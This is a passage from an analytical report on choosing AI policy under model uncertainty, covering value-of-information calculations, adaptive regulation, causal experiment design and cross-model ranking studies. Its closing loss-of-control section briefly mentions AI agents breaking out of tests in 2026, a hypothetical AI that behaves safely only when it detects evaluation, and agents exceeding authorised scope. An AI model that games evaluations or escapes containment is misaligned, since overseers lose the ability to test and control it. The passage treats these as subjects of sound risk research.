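Suppose each AI policy costs $300 million. C lowers the chance of harm by 3 percentage points, which is $100 million per point. Choosing after the displacement study lowers it by an expected 3.44 points. At C's cost per point, the extra 0.44 points make the study worth $44 million.

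Barrett's example has two options. Tracking and redirecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion and help only against those we can see coming. A year's stockpile of food for everyone would cost $1.8 trillion and help after an impact by an asteroid or a dark comet, or after a nuclear war. Each would reduce the risks it addresses by between 10% and 90%.

If the analysis includes nuclear war, stockpiling is more cost-effective than tracking on average and comes first in 80% of simulations, and perfect information is worth $2 billion. Without nuclear war, tracking comes first in 99.9% of simulations, and perfect information is worth $400 million. Barrett presents these figures as illustrations and treats the value of perfect information as an upper limit on the value of real research.

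The $400 million is hard to reconcile with the rule that information has value only if it can change the choice. Barrett says the formula can give research a positive value even if the best option stays the same. But people with coherent beliefs can't expect research to raise, on average, their estimate of an option's effect, because if they did, they would already have raised it. So if research never changes the choice or its cost, the expected gain should be zero. The $2 billion is easier to believe because research has a fair chance of changing the choice in that case.

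Leaving nuclear war out of the example reverses the ranking, which also shows how much a model's scope matters. Barrett suggests starting with rough estimates for all the main risks and options, then using the value of information to decide where to add detail. This approach would suit AI policy, where SaferAI's detailed cyber models leave out most of the policies a government might compare.

### When a better model is worth building

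Strong and Oakley (2014), in *When is a model good enough?*, apply the same reasoning to the model itself. They add a discrepancy term to each step that may be too simple, judge how large each error could be, and calculate what it would be worth to learn those errors. That value is roughly the most a better model could be worth, because added detail usually brings new uncertain numbers.

Strong (2012), in *Managing Structural Uncertainty in Health Economic Decision Models*, a doctoral thesis, tries the method on an old model of HIV treatment. The model moves patients between four health states in yearly steps and compares one drug with a combination of two. The combination costs £45,402 more per patient and adds 3.86 years of life, or about £11,750 per year gained. Strong values a year of life at £12,000 to make the decision a close one, then considers three possible flaws separately:

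| Possible flaw in the model | Value of learning the error, per patient | Share of total EVPI |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of death rises over time | £7.86 | 2% |
| The second drug's benefit fades | £110.21 | 33% |
| A patient's past states affect later changes | £699.06 | 73% |

The first flaw is real but not worth fixing for this decision. The third seems well worth fixing, although the estimated value of fixing it is high partly because Strong allowed for a wide range of errors there. At £30,000 per year of life, the combination is clearly the better choice, and learning the size of any of the errors is worth almost nothing. The model is equally crude at both prices, so whether it is good enough depends on the decision.

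Strong's other example, a model of a programme to encourage exercise, shows that the method can identify the weak part of a model without revealing that the model is too optimistic. The model had 48 discrepancy terms, each with an average of zero, and they correctly identified the part that most needed work. When Strong rebuilt that part to let people gradually give up exercising, the estimated net benefit fell from £247 to £71 per person.

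In the AI example, suppose C's loss is equally likely to be 6 or 8 under every graph, depending on how well companies actually comply with security standards. Learning which would be worth 0.45, because the government would choose B if the loss were 8. That is about as much as the displacement study is worth, even though knowing how well companies comply wouldn't show which of the three graphs is right.

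### The cost of waiting

If waiting for the displacement study adds more than 0.44 units of loss, the government should choose C now. To turn that into time, suppose expected loss builds up evenly over the period and the government takes no action during a fraction *t* of it. Waiting pays only if

$$10t + 6.56\,(1 - t) < 7$$

which requires *t* to be below about 0.13. If the period is five years, the study has to finish within eight months. A study that was always right could take almost 14 months.

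But the government can act while it waits for a study. B and C both dominate taking no action, so no finding about the three graphs could make inaction the best choice. If the study takes a fifth of the period and the government adopts C in the meantime, the expected loss is 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 6.56 = 6.65. This assumes that switching policies later adds little to the loss.

The government could instead start with A and repeal it if the study reports displacement. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 7.5 + 0.8 × 6.56 = 6.75 if repeal brings the displaced training runs back, and 7.5 if they never come back. In the second case, repeal would not help under the one graph where it was needed, so the government would do best to keep licensing even after a report of displacement, and the study would be worthless. So when two policies look similar, there is a good case for first trying the one that is easier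 to undo.

This bears on the dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes various researchers and commentators who want governments to avoid highly committal policies until the evidence is compelling. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) counters that regulators may have to act on incomplete information, especially where harm could spread quickly through connected systems. In the example, the first position is reasonable for licensing if displacement is irreversible, but it gives no reason to delay security standards that the government could later repeal.

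Economists disagree about how fast to adopt AI, partly because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and then faster, while society learns about the risks. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that learning in this model doesn't depend on how widely people use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, considers the case where regulators learn about harms only from real use. They then learn nothing by delaying, which generally favours faster adoption, and more so if adoption is reversible.

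Each assumption is probably right for some harms. Regulators can learn how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice only by watching people use it, and they can correct the problem afterwards. Learning about a catastrophe this way means risking the catastrophe. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments while the damage is still limited, which partly answers this objection.

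### Pilots, sunset clauses and triggers

A government can learn from a policy after adopting it. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that, by default, rules for new technologies be designed for later revision, because regulators start with little information and the technology keeps changing. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) advises governments to act on the best evidence available, state what they don't know, and revise their controls as they learn.

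A pilot applies a policy on a small scale or for a short time. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, which stops a bad law from remaining in force by default but can also let a good one lapse. Both can give misleading results if companies know that the rule is temporary. Moving a training run abroad is expensive, so a developer may not do it to avoid a license requirement that will expire in two years. A pilot could then show no training runs moving abroad even though a permanent law would cause many to move.

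An adaptive pathway sets out a sequence of policies and the signs that will trigger a move from one to the next. London's long-term flood plan works this way. Engineers monitor sea level and other indicators, and a faster rise brings forward the decision on replacing the Thames Barrier.

Suppose the government starts with licensing and commits itself to replacing it with security standards as soon as a large run moves to an unregulated developer. Under the displacement graph this happens with probability 0.5 per period, and under the other two graphs it never does. If repeal brings the runs back, the expected losses are

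| Period | Licensing with the trigger | Security standards throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.50 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 6.80 | 7.00 |
| 3 | 6.45 | 7.00 |
| Total | 20.75 | 21.00 |

The pathway has a higher expected loss in the first period and comes out ahead only in the third. With five-year periods, that is a very long time to keep to one plan for AI. Using earlier signs, such as contracts for data centres abroad, would set off the trigger sooner but produce more false alarms. If the runs don't come back, the expected loss is at least 7.5 in every period and the pathway never comes out ahead.

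Setting the trigger in advance makes it harder for a government to explain away bad news, but it also lets others game the trigger. A developer that dislikes licensing could move one training run abroad just to get the law repealed.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, companies test products under supervision, with temporary relief from some of the usual rules. Britain's financial regulator opened the first in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions had adopted them by the early 2020s, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). The OECD thinks sandboxes should also produce evidence for reforming regulation.

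Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and sandbox testing, then use the results to release or withdraw the system. In their model this gives the best outcome for society. A tax on expected harm falls short of it because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they expect. *Robust Technology Regulation* favours a fixed tax with a hard limit on use, and the regulator can adjust the limit as it becomes more or less confident about safety.

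Confidence should grow slowly if the only evidence is that no disaster has happened, as with the harmless periods under licensing in the earlier calculation. Nobody can withdraw a system after its developer releases the weights. Some tests led to incidents in 2026, so a sandbox needs good isolation.

### Experiments that distinguish causal graphs

Observational data can't separate Markov equivalent graphs, but an experiment often can. *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (Eberhardt, 2012) shows how randomising one variable can distinguish three such graphs. Suppose audits are correlated with both press scrutiny and incidents. Scrutiny may lead to audits, which then affect incidents; incidents may lead to audits, which then attract scrutiny; or audits may affect both. If a regulator assigns audits by lottery, only incidents will differ between audited and unaudited developers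 in the first case, only scrutiny in the second, and both in the third.

Researchers have developed ways to choose such experiments. Some guarantee finding the whole graph at the lowest cost. Others, including the one in *Optimal Experiment Design for Causal Discovery from Fixed Number of Experiments* (2017), reveal as much of it as possible with a fixed number of experiments. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) describes both approaches, as well as work that allows for hidden common causes, which a regulator would almost certainly face.

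Zemplenyi and Miller (2021), in *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure*, use the results so far to choose each next intervention, aiming to reduce entropy as quickly as possible. Entropy here measures how widely probability is spread across the possible causal graphs. Their method did well against the alternatives in simulations, and they also applied it to protein-signalling data. *Interventions, Where and How?* (2022) presents a method that chooses both the variable to intervene on and the value to set it to. For audits, choosing the value might mean deciding between a two-day inspection and a two-month one.

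Choosing the study that most reduces entropy makes sense for a scientist, but it can lead a government to the wrong study. In the AI example, learning whether the practice graph is right would reduce entropy by 0.88 bits, compared with 0.72 for displacement. But learning about displacement would reduce expected loss more, by 0.9 units compared with 0.7. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) chooses experiments to answer a particular causal question rather than to learn the whole graph, which is closer to what a government needs. A regulator could go further and choose the experiments that most reduce expected loss.

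When a regulator can't run an experiment, it can ask experts about individual arrows. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) treats their answers as noisy evidence and updates the probabilities of the graphs by Bayes' rule. An expert who is right about displacement 80% of the time is worth as much as the study in the example, and probably costs much less. Asking a second expert who has read the same papers adds little information.

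### Experiments a regulator could run

The most practical experiment is an audit lottery, perhaps among products or data centres rather than whole companies. A regulator could then test whether audits improve practice by counting the security failures found in later inspections.

The lottery has to be large enough to be informative. Castelletti and Consonni (2022), in *Bayesian sample size determination for causal discovery*, calculate how large each intervention study must be to have a good chance of giving strong and correct evidence about an arrow's direction. By the sample-size calculation used earlier for rare harms, about 23 developers in each group would be enough if audits cut the share of developers with an incident from 60% to 20%. If audits cut it only to 50%, the regulator would need about 390 in each group, far more than the number of leading AI developers.

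A regulator could also randomise when companies must begin to follow security standards. But if everyone knows the dates, some companies will prepare early and the measured effect will be too small. Sandboxes are less useful here because companies volunteer for them. This brings back the confounding in the audit example unless the regulator assigns places by lottery.

Displacement is the hardest of the disputed links to test. A government could randomly vary license fees or processing times and see whether developers who face higher fees or longer waits move more runs abroad. But only a few companies make very large runs, they would probably object to unequal treatment, and their response to small changes in fees may be a poor guide to their response to a strict law. Before funding such a study, the government should ask whether its result could be right more than 61% of the time.

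## Do rankings survive disagreement between models?

A government doesn't need to find out which causal graph is right if its options rank in the same order under all the plausible graphs. Jackson and colleagues raise this possibility in their account of a workshop with 22 experts on AI risk. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage and still rank intervention A above B and B above C.

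Jackson and colleagues do not test the idea, and nobody seems to have run several independent AI risk models on the same list of policies. Researchers in epidemiology, medicine and economics have made such comparisons. The ranking was fairly stable in two studies of epidemics, partly because of how the researchers set up the comparison. In a study of surgery, changing the rule for weighting the models reversed the choice.

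### The case for keeping several models

Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models, partly because different questions call for different ones. Checking whether a system has crossed a risk threshold requires a model that is accurate near the threshold, while choosing between safeguards requires one that correctly represents how each safeguard lowers risk. They also think comparing models with different assumptions is the most defensible way to handle deep uncertainty, because disagreement between the models shows which assumptions matter most.

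Jackson and colleagues suggest combining the models' results by Bayesian model averaging, which in weather forecasting has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw collection of forecasts. Weather forecasters find out every day how well each model did, but AI catastrophes provide no such record, so they propose some checks that don't need outcomes. For example, an analyst can test whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. Jackson and colleagues accept that a model can pass such checks and still be wrong.

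A model that covers only some scenarios gives a lower bound on total risk, which Jackson and colleagues think may be good enough for setting priorities. The bound is good enough only if the missing scenarios don't favour one of the options. Suppose one policy prevents 4 units of the harm a model counts and another prevents 3. If the second policy also prevents 2 units in scenarios the model leaves out, it is better, and every model with the same gap will rank the two policies in the wrong order.

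### Measuring agreement between rankings

Kendall's tau is a standard measure of how similar two rankings are. It looks at every pair of options and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (*S*) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (*O*). If there are *N* pairs and no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{S - O}{N}$$

Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1. A value of 0 means that the rankings agree on half the pairs.

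The four options in the loss table form six pairs. The table below shows which option in each pair has the lower loss.

| Pair | Compute graph | Practice graph | Displacement graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | B |
| A and C | A | C | C |
| A and no action | A | A | No action |
| B and C | C | B | C |
| B and no action | B | B | B |
| C and no action | C | C | C |

The compute graph agrees with each of the other two graphs on three of the six pairs, so tau is 0 in both cases. The practice and displacement graphs agree on four pairs and disagree on two, so their tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The three values average 0.11.

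That average depends on which options are listed. Without "no action", only three pairs of options remain, and the average falls to −0.33. An analyst could therefore make rival models look more consistent by adding options that nobody wants.

Tau also weights every pair equally. If two models disagree only about the order of the best two of four options, tau is 0.67. It is also 0.67 if they disagree only about the order of the worst two, though that disagreement doesn't affect the decision. It makes sense to report how often each option ranks first, and how large its regret is when it doesn't.

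Small differences in loss may be within a model's margin of error, in which case the analyst should report a tie. A version called tau-b allows for this:

$$\tau_b = \frac{S - O}{\sqrt{(N - T_1)(N - T_2)}}$$

Here *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings, and *S* and *O* count only pairs that are tied in neither. If a difference of 1 unit or less counts as a tie, tau-b for the practice and displacement graphs is 4/5, or 0.8, because both pairs they disagreed on were within 1 unit under one of the graphs. For the compute and displacement graphs it is −0.2, and for the compute and practice graphs it stays at 0. The practice and displacement graphs therefore broadly agree, which plain tau did not show.

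Ties of this kind don't always fit into a ranking. With losses of 7, 7.8 and 8.6 and the same margin, the first option ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first beats the third. A list of pairwise results can show this.

The most cautious summary is a partial order, which includes only the pairs that every model ranks the same way. In the example, it shows only that B and C are each better than no action, which dominance had already settled.

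An analyst can also treat conflicting models as voters, as *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* does. Each of the three graphs ranks a different policy first, so a vote on first choices is a tie. In pairwise votes, C beats both A and B two to one, and B beats A two to one. These votes ignore how far apart the policies are in each model, and they count near-copies of a model as separate voters.

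### Ebola: 37 models and five interventions

Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, reran 37 published models of the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Each simulation started with 10 infectious people in a population of 10,000. With no intervention, the models projected between 184 and 9,887 cases.

They then compared five interventions, assuming that each would change the quantity it targeted by 30%. Reducing transmission at funerals came first in 22 of the 37 models and in the top two in 29. Reducing transmission in the community came first in 10 and in the top two in 33. Lowering the death rate among patients, which also means fewer infectious bodies, came first in three models, and reducing transmission in hospitals came first in two. Getting more patients into hospital never came first.

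The agreement on funerals is mostly an artefact, so it gives the hypothesis less support than it appears to. Of the 37 models, 22 don't represent funerals separately, and 21 of those put funerals first. Of the 15 models that do, only one put them first.

The way Li and colleagues added the missing interventions explains this. The 17 simplest models have a single transmission rate that covers the community, hospitals and funerals. To simulate a 30% cut in funeral transmission, Li and colleagues multiplied that rate by 1 − 0.3*P*, where *P* is the share of transmission at funerals. They calculated *P* from the average parameters of the eight most detailed models and used the same averages for the other four interventions. All 17 models therefore had to rank the interventions in the same order, apart from chance variation in the simulations, however much their case numbers differed.

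Six of the eight detailed models ranked reducing community transmission first. Their averaged parameters can still favour funeral measures, presumably because funerals play a very large role in one or two of the models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their choices for the simpler models may have made the comparison less fair. Their broader finding, that community and funeral measures were generally the best two, is more reliable because it also held in the detailed models.

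The rankings depended heavily on the assumed size of each effect. Reducing community transmission came first in 10 models when every intervention achieved a 30% cut, but in 32 when its cut rose to 50% and the others stayed at 30%. Li and colleagues also left out costs, although a 30% cut may be much harder to achieve in one place than in another.

One part of the hypothesis holds up. With equal weights on the models, learning which one was right would reduce expected cases by 11%. Learning only the type of structure would reduce them by 9%, and learning only whether the true model projects many cases or few would reduce them by 1%. The public argument at the time was mainly about the number of cases, which hardly affected the choice. The 9% is less certain, because it partly reflects the treatment of the simpler models, and the 17 simplest hold 46% of the total weight. *Vote-processing rules*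 cites similar research on foot-and-mouth disease, in which the relative merits of control measures became clear fairly early in an outbreak, when projections of its size still differed widely.

### COVID-19: 16 teams and four reopening strategies

In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (2023), Shea, Borchering and colleagues asked 16 teams when an American county of about 100,000 people should reopen its nonessential workplaces. The teams used 17 models to project the six months from May 2020, and Shea and colleagues averaged the results, weighting each team equally.

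| Strategy | Fewer infections than with immediate reopening | Days closed (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | 82% | 184 |
| Reopen when daily cases fall to 5% of their peak | 66% | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | 46% | 96 |
| Reopen immediately | – | 0 |

The individual models mostly ranked the strategies in the same order for infections, deaths and peak hospital admissions, although their projections varied widely in size. Their results differed more for the probability of a new outbreak, which was high under every strategy (71% even if workplaces stayed closed). The ranking by days closed was exactly the reverse of the ranking by infections (tau = −1). Even where the models' rankings matched, a county still had to decide how much economic loss to accept.

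The models differed more than the Ebola models did. They included simulations of individual people and a neural network. Shea and colleagues found no feature of the models that explained the differences in ranking, and they describe the consistency as unexpected, given how little anyone knew about the effects of closures at the time. But all four strategies use the same measure for different lengths of time. Any model in which workplace contacts spread the virus will tend to rank longer closures higher, so this was an easy test. Comparing closures with mask rules or mass testing would have been much harder.

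Some of the early disagreement came from unclear definitions. In the first round, the teams counted "days closed" from different starting dates. One strategy also set the reopening point at 1% of the peak, which several models never reached, so in those models it was the same as staying closed. Shea and colleagues clarified the definitions and changed the 1% to 5% before the second round. Models of AI policy could easily disagree for the same reason if teams define a word like "audit" differently.

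Shea and colleagues also compared the projections with 84 real counties that kept their restrictions. The median number of deaths was 48, against a projected 73, and the projected range was much wider than the observed one. This comparison is a useful check on the size of the projections for one strategy, but it can't confirm the ranking of all four strategies.

### Surgery: the same data and opposite choices

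Jackson, Thompson and Sharples (2009), in *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging*, studied two operations for a dangerous swelling of the aorta. (They also wrote the earlier defibrillator study, but the workshop paper is by a different Jackson.) The newer operation repairs the artery from the inside and costs about £4,000 more per patient than the older one, which is open surgery. A health service must therefore decide whether the newer operation's benefits are worth the extra money. The usual measure of benefit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in poor health as less than a full year.

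Three effects were uncertain. Patients with the condition may die of heart and circulatory disease more often than other people, the newer operation may increase those deaths, and it may also increase later deaths from the swelling. The evidence for the last effect was six deaths after the newer operation and one after open surgery. Including or omitting each effect gives eight models. If all three effects are real, the newer operation costs more than open surgery and does slightly less good. If none is real, it costs £19,800 per QALY gained.

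Jackson, Thompson and Sharples compared two criteria for weighting the models. Both reward a model for fitting the data and penalise it for each extra parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is designed to favour models that predict well, and has a constant penalty of 2 per parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the marginal likelihood, and its penalty per parameter is the logarithm of the sample size, a penalty of about 7 here.

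| | AIC weights | BIC weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the model with all three effects | 31% | 0.4% |
| Weight of the model with none of them | 3% | 56% |
| Average cost per QALY gained | £92,800 | £24,900 |
| Probability that the newer operation is worth buying at £20,000 per QALY | 7% | 35% |
| The same probability at £40,000 per QALY | 30% | 80% |

A health service that pays up to £20,000 per QALY should choose open surgery whether it uses AIC or BIC weights. If it pays up to £40,000, it should choose open surgery under AIC weights but the newer operation under BIC weights. Jackson, Thompson and Sharples prefer AIC because death after surgery is too complex for any of the eight models to be literally true, and the same argument would apply to AI policy.

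All eight models use the same patient states and extend about three years of trial follow-up to a whole lifetime. The averaging also leaves out uncertainty about whether 5% or 8% of patients die within 30 days of open surgery, which the trial couldn't resolve. Using 8% in the model with all three effects makes the newer operation beneficial, at £42,000 per QALY, instead of costlier and slightly worse. The ranking was therefore sensitive to the weights and to an assumption outside the average. *Model Averaging in the Presence of Structural Uncertainty about Treatment Effects* likewise found that different structural assumptions could change the choice of treatment.

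### Interest rates: a good rule that fails badly in a few models

Central banks raise and lower interest rates to keep inflation and output steady. The Taylor rule sets the rate according to current inflation and output. In *Model Uncertainty and Policy Evaluation*, Brock, Durlauf and West (2004) compared it with a rule that also uses the previous quarter's rate. They used 128 models of the American economy, divided equally between two theories of how people form expectations about inflation. Within each theory, the models differ only in how many past quarters of inflation and output they include. They judged each rule by its loss, a weighted sum of the long-run variances of inflation, output and changes in the interest rate.

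Under one theory, the alternative rule had a lower loss than the Taylor rule in all 64 models. Under the other, which assumes that people expect inflation to continue as in the recent past, the alternative also did better, except in a few improbable models where it made the economy unstable.

Those few models can decide the ranking. In an unstable model, the long-run variances grow without limit, so the average loss of the alternative rule is infinite if any such model has a positive weight. The alternative rule does better in more models, but the Taylor rule has the lower expected loss. In practice, a central bank would abandon the alternative rule before the variances grew that large, so the comparison depends on how quickly it would notice the instability.

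The agreement between the other models is weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of models. They all have the same three-equation form and assume that the economy worked in the same way from 1970 to 2002, which Brock and colleagues admit is doubtful. Brock and colleagues also chose the alternative rule's settings to suit the most probable model under each theory, so it is unsurprising that the rule did well in very similar models.

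Brock and colleagues recommend reporting a policy's average loss across models, how much that loss varies between models, and how much the best policy varies. In the AI example, the loss varies by 10 units for licensing (A) and 3 for audits (B), and is the same in every model for security standards (C).

### AI-enabled cyber risk

Rankings stayed stable in the epidemic studies partly because the models shared much of their structure, researchers could observe cases and deaths, and the interventions acted on known routes of infection.

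Cyber models share a lot of structure. Several draw on the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attack steps, and SaferAI's nine models all multiply the same four factors. This can produce the same false agreement as in the Ebola study. If each policy cuts one of the four factors by a fixed percentage, the policy with the largest cut ranks first in all nine models. Tau would be 1 for every pair of models, but the supplied percentages would entirely determine the ranking.

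A shared mistake can also put the policies in the wrong order. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Suppose an attack has two steps and an AI system has a 50% chance of being able to do each. If the abilities are independent, a security rule that adds a third such step halves the chance of success, from 25% to 12.5%, so every model that assumes independence would rank it above a police operation that removes 40% of attackers. But if a system that can do one step can do them all, the third step achieves nothing and the police operation is better.

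Outcomes are only partly observable. Cyberattacks are common, but estimates of the damage differ widely between sources, and the databases that track software flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part. As attackers use AI more routinely, it will become harder to know how well they would have done without it. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually have to measure this with recruited participants.

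Fixing security holes or restricting access to an AI model affects identifiable steps of an attack, but the effect of licensing depends on how developers respond, which the attack models don't cover. Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other, sometimes within hours, while most of the attack models describe a single moment. Different models are therefore more likely to rank narrow defensive measures in the same order than to do so for licensing and audits.

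A study modeled on Shea and colleagues' COVID-19 study would be a practical way to test whether rankings survive disagreement between models. Several teams could rank the same five or six cyber policies twice, with a discussion in between to settle definitions. In the COVID-19 study, the median team spent about 64 working hours, and the whole exercise took roughly two months. To avoid false agreement, each team should draw its own causal graph and make its own estimates of each policy's effects. The list should include different kinds of policy, not just stricter and looser versions of one.

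### Loss of control

None of the three conditions clearly holds for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jackson and colleagues note that this field has no equivalent of the MITRE catalogue and no historical cases to help map the possible routes to harm. Many models start from Carlsmith's six steps, so they may resemble one another anyway, and their agreement would be weak evidence that those steps are the right ones.

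Nobody has observed the outcome under any policy. In health economics, researchers can at least follow patients for a few years, but Strong points out that the lack of data on total costs and health effects under each option still limits the use of model averaging. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke out of their tests, provide some evidence about the earlier steps toward a lasting loss of control, but not about how often such events would lead to one.

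People also disagree about how policies would work. In the practice graph, audits reduce the expected loss from 10 to 5 and security standards reduce it to 7. Suppose someone adds a graph in which a dangerous system behaves safely whenever it detects a test. Audits would then find nothing and leave the loss at 10, while security standards might still reduce it to 7. Which policy ranks higher would depend on whether AI systems can recognise tests, which participants at the workshop raised as a concern about current evaluations.

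Researchers can study that question directly, for instance by comparing how a system behaves when a test is obvious and when it closely resembles ordinary use, or by measuring how often agents exceed their authorised scope under different safeguards. They could use the results to rank safeguards by their effect on one step and to replace guesses in several models. But the experiments would not show how much an escape at that step adds to the chance of catastrophe, so it would still be hard to compare these safeguards with a policy that works at a different step.
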